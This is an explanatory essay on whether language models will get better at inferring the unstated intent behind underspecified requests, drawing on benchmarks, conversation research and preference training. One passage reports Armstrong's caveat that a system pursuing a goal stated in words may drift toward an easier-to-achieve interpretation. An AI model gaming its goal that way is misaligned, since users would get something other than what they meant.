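# Will the gap between cheap AI output and what people want narrow as language models improve?

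## What the gap is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. People direct it by typing instructions in ordinary language, and it can write letters, reports and working computer code within minutes and at little cost. But the instructions seldom include everything the person wants. For example, someone who runs a small clinic might type only "make a booking page for my clinic". That leaves open whether patients pick a time themselves or send a request for the receptionist to confirm, how long appointments last, and whether new patients get longer ones. It also leaves open which staff take bookings and on which days, whether patients can cancel the evening before, and whether the page has to write to the clinic's existing calendar. Nor does it specify where the page may store the reason for a visit, which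 the law in many countries treats as sensitive. The owner knows the answers to most of these questions and would spot a wrong one at once, but typed none of them.

The *request* is what the user writes, and the *intent* is what the user wants the result to be, whether or not they said it. *Unstated intent* is the part of the intent that the request leaves out. A request is *underspecified* when it fits several results but the user would accept only some of them, as with the clinic owner's request. *The gap* is the difference between what a model produces from an ordinary request and what the same model produces from a complete description of what the user wants. If a model produces a page that crashes even with a complete description, that failure is not part of the gap.

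### Understanding the request and doing the work

Two abilities go into a good result: working out the intent from the request and its context (*intent inference*), and carrying out the task once the intent is known (*execution*). Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, relate them in a formula:

P(result | context) = Σ over intents of P(result | intent) × P(intent | context)

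The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance that the model produces a particular result given its context, which includes the request, the earlier conversation and any attached files. The inference term, P(intent | context), is the weight the model gives to one interpretation of what the user wants. The execution term, P(result | intent), is the chance of that result if that interpretation were settled. The sum covers every interpretation the context allows.

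A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Suppose the clinic owner wants patients to book confirmed times. The model chooses that reading with probability 0.3, and otherwise chooses a form that only sends a request to the receptionist. Whichever reading it chooses, it builds the page correctly 90% of the time, and the wrong reading never yields the right page. The owner then gets the right page with probability 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. Perfect execution would raise that to 30%. Raising the probability of the right reading to 0.8, with the same execution, would raise it to 72%.

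A model can fill in unstated intent in three ways. It can guess, which works to the extent that the context supplies the missing detail. It can ask the user a *clarifying question*. Or it can act on one interpretation and revise, which may require *backtracking* (withdrawing an interpretation that proved wrong and the work built on it). People mix all three, helped by *common ground* (what the parties to a conversation take each other to know and accept) and by *repair* (the ways speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding). Answering questions takes the user's time, so a sensible assistant would weigh each one by its *value of information*, which is how much better the expected result becomes if the user answers before the assistant acts. For the clinic, the question about confirmed times has high value and one about the colour of the button has very little.

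In 1968 Warren Teitelman added a facility named DWIM, for "do what I mean", to a version of Lisp. As Teitelman (1972) describes in *Automated programmering*, DWIM guessed the intended command when a user mistyped one. Given DEFIN, it printed the correction DEFINE and carried on. It asked for approval before changing a user's program, but took silence beyond a set time as consent. The user could undo every correction. DWIM also more readily treated an error as swapped letters when the user was a fast typist.

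DWIM could rely on guesses because it attempted only simple corrections. Interlisp's *DWIM*, the manual chapter on a later version, limits it to errors that another Lisp programmer could correct without any information about the program's purpose. Getting the clinic's booking page right depends on knowing its purpose. Teitelman saw working from purpose as the next step, and closed his paper by hoping to represent "the intent behind a user request" so that users could be less specific.

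The question came back in 2020, when OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3, a language model that only continued the text it was given. Marcus and Davis (2020) reported major problems in every domain of reasoning and comprehension they tried. They published the results of 157 tests, which a colleague with access had run for them, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They took the failures as evidence that GPT-3 lacked the abilities being tested. Others replied that GPT-3 might be capable of a task and still not attempt it, because the most likely continuation of a text is sometimes a bad answer.

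Much of the argument was about a story in which GPT-3 wrote the part of John, a character who could not learn to tell balanced brackets from unbalanced ones. The question was whether GPT-3 was unable to do the task or had predicted that John would fail. One reader tried settings that gave no reason to predict a wrong answer, such as a calculator and a programming prompt, and got mostly poor answers, which points to lack of ability. Another case suggests that GPT-3 had an ability the original prompt did not bring out. It gave serious answers to nonsense questions until someone added examples to the prompt in which the answerer objected to nonsense, and then it objected too.

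Both sides could be right about different failures, and no one could tell from a single failed prompt which term of the formula was at fault. In January 2022, Fortune (2022) described GPT-3 as an alignment problem for OpenAI. Alignment is the field's word for getting a system to do what people want. OpenAI responded with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on people's judgements of its answers.

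### Two test designs

A researcher can separate the two terms by giving a model the same task with and without a full statement of the user's intent, then comparing the results. Two designs do this.

A *redaction test* hides details of a complete specification and measures how many the model recovers. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes one for image generation. The test starts with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. One language model breaks each description into single details and attaches a yes-or-no check to each, such as whether the car is red. The procedure then hides between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring the important ones and varying the number so that asking a fixed number of questions would not work. Another model rewrites the remaining details as a short, natural request.

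The assistant under test receives only that request. It may question a *simulated user*, a language model that has the whole description and is instructed to volunteer nothing. The assistant then writes its own description of the image, and a language model judge counts how many of the hidden details appear in it.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered 14.8% of the hidden details by guessing when it could not ask questions. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, enough in principle to recover them all, it recovered 27.7%. After being trained to ask questions, it recovered 78.2%, while its score without questions stayed about the same.

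The 14.8% should not be read as a general limit on guessing, because descriptions of arbitrary photographs include incidental details that a request wouldn't reveal, such as a cat on the left of a street. A booking page is easier to guess because it follows conventions. Material supplied with the request can also show what the user wants. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) covers tasks in which background material accompanied the user's question. Only 23.3% of the requirements for a good answer followed from the question alone, but 95.5% had a traceable source in the material. When the researchers explicitly prompted the model to extract requirements, it recovered 94.4% of a held-out set. It did not do so reliably in ordinary use, so it could miss unstated intent that was available in the material.

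A *sharded conversation* splits a complete instruction into pieces and reveals them over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for code, database queries, arithmetic and three other kinds of task. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to stockpile 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in separate turns. A model given only the rate and the target may well answer three hours. It has to drop that answer when the user mentions the melting, which makes the correct answer five hours.

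In separate tests, each model also received the whole original instruction and, as a check on the rewording, all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. Across 15 models, scores with the list averaged 95.1% of scores with the original, so the rewording does not explain the much larger loss in conversation. A conversation ended only when the model had answered correctly or the simulated user had nothing left to reveal, so a model that failed had received the entire instruction by the end. In a redaction test, however, a detail stays hidden unless the assistant guesses it or asks about it. Redaction tests are therefore useful for studying guesses and questions, while sharded conversations can show whether a model revises its answer.

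Results from sharded conversations also cast some doubt on Liu and colleagues' assumption that, once the intent is fixed, the rest of the conversation has no effect on execution. On four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues ran a version in which the user restated every piece in one last message. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 in the plain sharded version but well below the 90.9 it reached when the same pieces arrived in a single opening message. The final message contained the whole intent, so the earlier turns still lowered the score. In a long conversation, inference and execution are harder to separate than the formula implies.

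Both designs need a record, written in advance, of everything the user wants. Without it, researchers can't distinguish details the model missed from details the user never cared about, and a simulated user has no basis for its answers. When M R and colleagues moved on to real participants, who wrote their own requests while looking at a target picture, they had no list of hidden details. They therefore had to drop the recovery score and measure how closely the output resembled the target.

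Because of this requirement, neither design includes people who discover what they want only when they see a draft, as often happens. Laban and colleagues call their simulation idealized and expect performance to drop more with real users. They also acknowledge that revealing one detail per turn can seem adversarial. But in a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, both models they tested became unreliable even when an instruction was split into only two parts.

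### What would count as narrowing

In an invented example, an older model scores 60 with full instructions and 30 without them, and a newer one scores 90 and 50. The *absolute gap* has grown from 30 points to 40, but the *relative loss*, which is the gap divided by the score with full instructions, has fallen from 50% to 44%. One person could therefore report that the gap is widening and another that it is narrowing, using the same four scores. A user who never writes full instructions is better off with the newer model, which scores 50 without them instead of 30.

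The relative figure reflects intent inference more closely than the absolute gap does. If full instructions leave no doubt about the intent, the score with them measures execution alone. If, in addition, a wrong reading never succeeds and the conversation does not impair execution, the score without full instructions is execution multiplied by inference. Dividing the second score by the first then gives inference, which is 30/60, or 0.50, for the older model and 50/90, or 0.56, for the newer one. The absolute gap depends on both execution and inference, and a model with better execution has more points to lose. Laban and colleagues make a similar point when they attribute the comparable losses of weak and strong models "in part" to how they defined the measure.

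Published scores show the same ambiguity. The averages for the first two models below cover all six of Laban and colleagues' tasks. The averages for the other three cover only the four tasks kept by Liu and colleagues, who put the pieces in a more logical order.

| Model | Full instruction | Sharded | Absolute gap (points) | Relative loss | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 24.5 | 19 | 43% | Laban and colleagues |
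| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 47.3 | 31 | 39% | Laban and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 33 | 38% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 44 | 48% | Liu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 34 | 36% | Liu and colleagues |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger absolute gap than Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, but a smaller relative loss, as in the invented case. GPT-5.2 had a larger absolute gap and a larger relative loss than the older GPT-4o-mini, and its sharded score was also lower. (Its four task scores with full instructions average 91.1, not the printed 92.7, but it did worse on both measures with either figure.) DeepSeek's model lost about as many points as GPT-4o-mini and a slightly smaller share of its score. Five models on a handful of tasks are too few to establish a trend.

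Secondhand figures also need care. Liu and colleagues describe the relative degradation in Laban and colleagues' data as roughly 60% for every model, but the models in that data kept about 61% of their full-instruction score on average and lost about 39%.

There are four views on how the gap will change, and they differ most clearly on whether models will ask questions when they should and whether they will abandon a wrong interpretation. The first is that as models get better at predicting text, they will also get better at predicting what people mean, and the gap will close. The second is that the missing details are often not in the context, so better prediction cannot supply them. The third is that models will learn to obtain those details if developers train them in conversation with users and reward the eventual result. The fourth is that models will produce more work than people can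 check, so mismatches will go unnoticed however well the models infer intent.

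## How people work out what a request means

### Filling in what a speaker leaves out

On the Friday before a public holiday, the owner of a clinic asks the receptionist to "put something on the door about Monday". The receptionist writes that the clinic will be closed. The owner never mentioned closing, and the same words could have been about a fire drill or a visiting specialist.

The philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1967 how listeners get from a speaker's words to the intent. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which means making each contribution "such as is required" by the purpose of the conversation (quoted in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986, *Referring as a collaborative process*). Grice divided this principle into four maxims, which Clark and Bangerter (2004) summarise in *Changing ideas about reference* as being informative without saying too much, having evidence for what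 one says, being relevant and being orderly.

The receptionist can learn something from what the owner left out. Both of them know that Monday is a holiday and that some patients turn up on holidays anyway. If the owner had wanted a notice about a fire drill, he would have had to mention the drill, because she couldn't have guessed it. He added nothing, so he probably wants the notice she can already write. In Liu and colleagues' formula, assuming cooperation raises P(intent | context) for interpretations that the speaker could expect the listener to reach, and lowers it for those that would have needed more words. This works only if the speaker is right about what the listener knows. A temporary receptionist from abroad might not know about the holiday, and someone typing to a language model often has little idea what the model knows.

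Leaving things out also saves effort. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2012) argued in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that ambiguity makes language more efficient, because context usually settles the meaning with little effort from the listener. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If a request has eight equally likely meanings, the wording needs three bits to single out one of them. If the situation has already ruled out six of the eight, one bit is enough, and the other two bits in a fully explicit request would repeat what the listener already knew. In general, the words need to supply only H(intent | situation), the uncertainty that remains once the listener takes the situation into account. On average, this is never more than H(intent), the uncertainty without that context.

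The argument also predicts that a language will reuse its easiest words for several meanings. The three researchers tested this in English, German and Dutch, and found that short, common and easily pronounced words tend to have more meanings than others. But reusing words saves effort only when the listener has the context. Otherwise, someone has to supply the missing information later, or the listener has to guess.

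### Building common ground

In Grice's account, the listener works out alone what a finished sentence means. In conversation, the speaker and listener often settle the meaning together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used a matching game to study how they do this. Two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed an abstract figure made from tangram pieces, which come from a Chinese shape puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs played six rounds, with the same figures in a new order each time.

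In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and finished with "the ice skater". The pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

Matchers did much to shape the descriptions in the early rounds. In the first round, they asked for more description on 36% of placements. On 37%, they added a detail of their own and asked the director to confirm it. By the sixth round, those figures had fallen to 3% and 2%. Occasionally a matcher replaced the director's description altogether. One director described a person carrying something and then an upside-down hat, and the matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed, stopped mentioning the hat, and used the matcher's description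 in the next round.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite evidence against the idea that practice alone shortened the descriptions. In earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, speakers shortened their descriptions less when they talked to a tape recorder than when a listener could answer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's own second argument is weaker. Within a round, each placement leaves fewer figures to confuse with the next one, so descriptions should get shorter towards the end. They did so by 4.6 words per position in the first round, but by only 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs took this to mean that agreed names had made the number of remaining figures nearly irrelevant. They may be right, but the decline may also have been small because directors were averaging only 8 words by then and had few left to cut.

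In the transcripts, directors also offered descriptions they suspected would not be enough. Many raised their pitch at the end, as in "the person ice skating that has two arms?", which invited the matcher to accept the description or ask for more. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this with a principle of *least collaborative effort*, which says that people try to minimise their combined work rather than the speaker's work alone. A speaker may lack the time to plan a perfect description, or the description may be too complex to give in one go. Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener needs to hear, and the easiest way to find out is to try a description.

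When people talk to each other, an underspecified request is often a sensible way to start, because the speaker expects the listener to ask for whatever is missing. Someone who types a short request to a language model may expect the same help.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term *grounding* for the process by which people add to their common ground. The speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and stumbles over the last word. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On Clark and Brennan's account, the man did not succeed in asking the question until she had understood it, even though he spoke it in his first turn.

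Listeners usually show acceptance less explicitly, by continuing to pay attention, saying "uh huh", or giving a reply that fits. People look for as much evidence of understanding as their purpose requires. In one study of British directory enquiries, callers, who needed the exact telephone number, repeated it back more than 70% of the time.

Evidence of understanding also takes more effort to get in some media than in others. In a study by Cohen that Clark and Brennan discuss, tutors explained how to assemble a pump, either by telephone or by keyboard. On the telephone, they would get the student to find a part, wait for a "yep", and then say what to do with it. On the keyboard, they tended to put both steps in one message. Producing a message and changing turns both take more effort at a keyboard, so people check understanding less often and in larger pieces. Clark and Brennan expect more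 misunderstandings as a result, and more work to repair each one. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes the same tendency in email, faxes and letters. In email, even silence is hard to interpret, since the other person may not have received the message, read it or understood it.

Clark and Brennan list eleven such costs, from planning an utterance to repairing it, but give no common unit for weighing one against another. Their framework can therefore explain many patterns after the fact more easily than it can predict them. The direction of the keyboard result still matters for language models, because most people use them by typing. A user cannot say "uh huh" or "no, the other one" while a model is writing a booking page, and may not get a chance to object until the page is finished. Unlike a human typist, the model also produces a long message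 with little effort, so nothing on its side encourages it to stop early and check.

### Repairing a misunderstanding

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses recordings of everyday talk to examine when people can begin to fix a problem in what was said. The speaker gets the first chance. Someone who says "this year" but means "this quarter" can correct it mid-sentence or just after finishing. The listener usually waits until the sentence is over, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker more time to notice the problem.

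If the speaker doesn't fix a problem in what they said, the listener can start a repair in the next turn. "Huh?" doesn't specify the problem, "who?" or a repeated word narrows it down, and "you mean...?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Listeners who know the right word often still point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. Some repairs fail, and the speaker gives up with something like "forget it".

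If the listener notices nothing wrong and simply replies, the speaker has one more chance to correct the misunderstanding. In one of the recordings, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach answers "Most of 'em" and points to several. Annie can tell from the answer that Zebrach has misunderstood, so she says that she means the roads, not the shelters, and Zebrach replies "Oh."

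Zebrach apparently thought the question was clear and so had no reason to ask for clarification. Only Annie could see the mistake, and she noticed it because Zebrach answered briefly and immediately. Like Annie, a user reading a model's first draft is the only one who can see that the request was misinterpreted, but the mistake may be hidden in several hundred lines of code.

Listeners began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes in the informal conversations that Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They counted 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of conversation in 12 languages, including Dutch, Mandarin and Argentine Sign Language. The count leaves out repairs that speakers begin themselves, which Schegloff and colleagues describe as more common. It also includes cases where the listener failed to hear, so it is not the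 rate at which people ask each other what they want.

In all 12 languages, listeners used the same three basic types of repair question: an open one such as "huh?", one about a particular part such as "who?", and a suggested interpretation such as "she had a boy?". They tended to choose the most specific type they could. The estimated chance of an open question was 39% in good conditions but rose to 78% with noise, which leaves the listener with less to be specific about. A specific question takes longer to ask, but the speaker can answer it with less effort, sometimes with just "yes".

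These repairs also took little effort. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the one turn they repaired. The people recorded were relatives and friends who already shared a great deal and could easily interrupt each other, so repairs probably take more effort between strangers who type.

### Withdrawing a wrong interpretation

Zebrach only had to answer again. A listener who has already acted on a wrong interpretation has more to undo and needs to backtrack. They have to recognise that the interpretation was wrong and find the work that depended on it, which is any work they would have done differently, or not at all, under the correct one. They then withdraw that work, keep the rest, and redo whatever the correct interpretation still requires.

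Suppose the clinic owner asks the receptionist to move Dr Osei's Thursday patients to Friday. He means this Thursday only, but she takes him to mean every Thursday from now on. She phones this week's six patients and gives them Friday appointments. Then she changes the permanent timetable, prints a new staff rota from it, writes to everyone with a later Thursday appointment, and lets a physiotherapist use the room on Thursdays.

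The next morning the owner, unaware of any misunderstanding, mentions that Dr Osei is looking forward to her one-day course. A one-day course would be an odd reason for a permanent change, so the receptionist asks, "Just this Thursday, you mean?" He says yes.

She restores the timetable and enters the change as a one-week exception. She reprints the rota, because it came from the wrong timetable. She writes again to the patients with later appointments and asks the physiotherapist to give the room back. The six patients she phoned keep their Friday appointments, because both interpretations required that.

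If she had corrected only the timetable, patients would have followed her first letter and come on the wrong day. Starting again from nothing would have meant phoning six people to cancel appointments that were right. Some of the work is also hard to undo, because the physiotherapist may already have booked clients into the room. A wrong guess therefore does more harm as more work is built on it, which makes asking first more valuable. If she had asked on the first day, the owner would have needed only a few seconds to answer.

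Research on conversation supports some parts of this account better than others. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that pairs sometimes reopened a description they had both accepted, and that any reason to suspect a mistake was enough to prompt this. But little in their game depended on an earlier agreement, because each figure had its own place. Schegloff et al. and Dingemanse et al. studied repairs to what someone had just said. None of these studies measured how reliably people find and undo a day's worth of dependent work, so the receptionist is an example of what a competent person can do, not of what people do on average. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also note that listeners sometimes let misunderstandings pass by pretending to understand, because asking might offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent.

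### When one side cannot see the trouble

The receptionist noticed her mistake because of a passing remark. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happens when one side can't detect such clues. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she described filming pairs of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. The system displayed instructions based on its designers' plan for each copying job. It tracked users' progress only through actions the machine could register, such as pressing a button or opening a cover.

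The users worked in pairs, so they told each other what they were trying to do and what they thought had happened. Suchman compared this talk with a record of what the machine could detect. Someone standing next to the copier would have heard the users' confusion and stepped in, but the help system had no access to what they said.

Suchman described two kinds of failure. In one, users did exactly what the designers intended but decided they had made a mistake. For example, a repeated instruction might mean that they should do the same with the next page, or that their first attempt had failed. In the other, users made a mistake that happened to match a step the designers had allowed for. The next instruction appeared as usual, so they took it as confirmation and went further wrong.

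The second failure is harder to repair. Annie could hear that Zebrach's answer did not fit her question. The copier's users got a response that seemed to fit, even though the machine had no representation of what they were trying to do, so neither they nor the machine had any sign that something needed fixing.

A language model has much more information about the user than the copier did, because its context contains everything the user types, including complaints and explanations. But in a typed conversation, it still can't detect when the user frowns, pauses for a long time over a draft, or gives up and fixes the result by hand.

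To match the receptionist, a machine would need to infer the likely intent and notice when that inference is doubtful. It would also need to ask a question when the answer is worth the user's time, recognise from the user's reaction when it has misunderstood, and discard that interpretation and the work based on it. The simulated users in redaction tests and sharded conversations state each missing detail outright, so neither design shows whether a model would have understood the remark about the one-day course.

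## The case that better prediction will close the gap

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, over and over, across a very large number of documents. Many of those documents record people asking for things. Someone on a programming forum asks how to sort a list by date, gets an answer, and replies "thanks, that worked" or "no, I meant newest first". The optimistic view of the gap starts from records like these:

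1. Text records what people asked for, what they got, and whether it satisfied them.
2. The wording of a request often leaves open how the exchange will go, so predicting it well requires some representation of what the person meant.
3. A model that gets better at predicting text will therefore get better at representing what people mean.
4. So models will fill in more and more unstated intent without having to ask.

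A small calculation shows how training might teach a model what people want. Suppose 80% of the people who ask for a list sorted by date want the newest items first, and the other 20% want the oldest first. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that came next, and the penalty can be measured in bits. Each time the text reveals which order someone wanted, a model that gives both orders equal weight gets a penalty of 1 bit. A model that weights them 80 to 20 gets an average penalty of 0.72 bits, so training pushes it towards what people usually want. If the surrounding text shows that the list is an email inbox, the split might be 95 to 5, and a model that uses this clue can reduce its average penalty to 0.29 bits, the lowest possible without further clues.

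The argument is weak between its third and fourth steps. Forum replies often misread the question, and a model that predicts forums accurately will predict the misreadings too. The argument must also assume that developers can get a model to use what it has learned about people's intent to give them what they want.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) based his case on how existing models behave. He was replying to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned for years that it would be hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagined a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a building and throws her out. Another, Nate Soares, used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron as instructed and floods the room. Barnett wrote that GPT-4,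 then OpenAI's newest model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. He expected this to become more apparent as models improved, and he did not expect them to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

Barnett said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the problem of identifying those values had been completely solved. His standard for an adequate solution was "about as good as humans". He relied on his experience of using the model and gave no measurements. The genie and the broom are easy cases, because practically everyone who wants a cauldron filled also wants the floor dry. Some of the clinic owner's unstated wishes are just as widely shared, since nobody wants a booking page that gives two patients the same slot. But the length of a new patient's appointment varies from clinic to clinic, and GPT-4's success with common sense is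 little evidence that it would get that right.

### Can behaviour show what someone wants?

Another objection, a theoretical one, is that a model could predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a version of this for systems that try to infer people's goals from their actions.

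The difficulty is that people make mistakes. Suppose the clinic owner looks at a draft of his booking page and deletes the button that lets patients cancel online. Perhaps he doesn't want online cancellations. Or perhaps he does want them, and deleted the button by mistake. Each explanation combines a goal with a way of choosing:

| Goal | Value of deleting the button | Value of keeping it | Way of choosing | Result |
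|---|---|---|---|---|
| No online cancellation | +1 | −1 | Takes the best option | Deletes it |
| Online cancellation | −1 | +1 | Takes the worst option | Deletes it |

It would be natural to watch the owner for longer and see whether he really does keep choosing badly. But this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann call a person's way of choosing a *planner*, written p. It takes a *reward function* R, which says how much the person values each outcome, and turns it into a *policy* π, which says what the person does in every situation. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. Given the reversed goal −R, it produces

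(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

For every explanation of a person's behavior that fits, another with the opposite goal fits equally well in every situation. The proof assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in each one, so further observation would add nothing.

Most people would reject the second row of the table because it seems contrived. Scientists usually prefer the simpler explanation in such cases, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long.

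Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One is that the owner wants nothing and just acts as he does. Another is that everything he does is exactly what he wanted at that moment, so he never makes a mistake. A sensible account of a person has to include the particular mistakes people make. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that these details make the sensible account longer than the absurd ones. They supported this part of their argument with evidence about human judgement, but stated it as a conjecture.

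They concluded that inferring goals requires *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these. A more powerful learner would need them too. People can judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the result mattered in practice. He pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed, but said that when he tried to lose to his young daughter without making it obvious, he sometimes failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. The same weak move can come from someone trying to win or someone trying to lose, and an observer needs context to tell which.

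Armstrong then argued that language models can supply the missing assumptions. People constantly write about why other people do things, and a model trained on that writing learns the assumptions behind it. He tested this by giving GPT-3 two short prompts in which Kasparov made the same poor queen move. GPT-3's answer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when he was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and that he probably cared more about encouraging his daughter when he was playing her. The second answer was easy because the prompt stated that he was trying to encourage her. Armstrong claimed only that GPT-3 had some judgement, and that later models would have more.

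The theorem still holds, as Armstrong acknowledged. By its definitions, everything people write is behaviour, including sentences such as "he obviously wants to win", so treating those sentences as a guide to people's goals is itself a normative assumption. This matters fairly little for the gap, because the user decides whether a result is acceptable and shares most of these assumptions with the people who wrote the training text. So the theorem does not rule out the prediction view, as long as the model learns from people's accounts of each other as well as from their actions.

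Armstrong had two caveats. A language model works with descriptions, so it could write well about "human flourishing" while a system built on it applied a different meaning. And people have no definition of flourishing that covers every future situation, so the system would have to extend the idea as people would. In the later discussion, he added that pursuing a goal stated in words would push a system's interpretation of those words towards something easier to achieve. These worries are more serious for a system told to improve the world than for one building a booking page, though the meaning of "make it easy for patients" could shift in the same way.

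A reader pointed out that sentences of the form "she did this, so she must have wanted that" are rare in text, and often incomplete because goals are hard to describe. This problem also applies to booking pages, and it casts doubt on the first step of the prediction argument. Text contains many requests and replies, but people seldom write down everything they wanted, and the clinic owner may never explain to anyone why he deleted the button.

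### Prediction and training on preferences

Someone else tried the Kasparov prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback gave the same sensible answers, while the original gave a wide range of creative but unhelpful answers. Both had learned from a huge amount of text, which suggests that learning to predict was not enough.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had already tested this properly. Theirs is the paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings.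 It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write high-scoring answers.

They did this at three sizes, measured by the number of adjustable values, called parameters, in the model. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. So training on preferences improved the answers more than increasing the model's size a hundredfold did, which is a problem for the view that larger models will follow people's intent simply because they are larger.

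The result better fits a more careful version of the prediction view, in which a model learns most of its grasp of intent by predicting text, and later training gets the model to use it. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when the researchers put a few examples at the start of GPT-3's prompt. The examples didn't change GPT-3 itself, so it must already have had some ability that an ordinary prompt left unused. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English. Its preference training contained very few examples of either, so it seems unlikely that the labellers taught it all of that.

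InstructGPT provides limited evidence about the gap itself. A labeller's preference depends on both how well an answer reflects the user's intent and how well it is written, so a well-written answer to the wrong question may beat a bad answer to the right one. The researchers asked labellers to infer what the user had wanted but to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removed some of the most underspecified requests. The labellers were also not the users, so at best InstructGPT learned how a careful stranger would interpret a request. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the labellers might have misjudged what users meant, and two labellers comparing the same answers agreed about 73% of the time.

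Later work supports the same division between what models learn from prediction and what further training adds. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) compares models at successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, already showed some skill at working out what a speaker meant. Training on example answers and then on preferences improved that skill.

Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, compared several base models. They collected 2,123 pairs of sentences, such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash", and put each pair into a text that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified. They then checked whether each model gave the text a higher probability with the correct labels than with the labels swapped. Guessing would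 score 0.50. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 0.53, and OPT scored 0.55. Two newer models, Llama 2 and Mistral, scored 0.65 and 0.74. Mistral has fewer parameters than OPT, so size cannot explain the improvement.

This partly fits the prediction view. In a second experiment, Wildenburg and colleagues gave the models sentences such as "The bag is on the chair. It is green", which leaves open whether the bag or the chair is green. Every model showed little uncertainty and interpreted the sentences much as it did fully specified versions. The newer models could recognize that information was missing when the text mentioned it, but otherwise they still settled on a default interpretation.

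### How often models meet requirements nobody stated

A default is fine if it is what the user wanted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens. They focused on software developers who write a standing prompt that has to work for many customers of a product, such as a travel assistant.

The researchers drew up 20 requirements that a developer might plausibly have for each of three tasks: explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Travel advice, for example, should mention visa rules and warn about weather that might affect the plans. About a third of the 60 requirements came from prompts that people had published. A language model proposed the rest, partly by brainstorming and partly by looking for faults in the output of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the requirements, and the researchers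 kept those that at least one of them found important.

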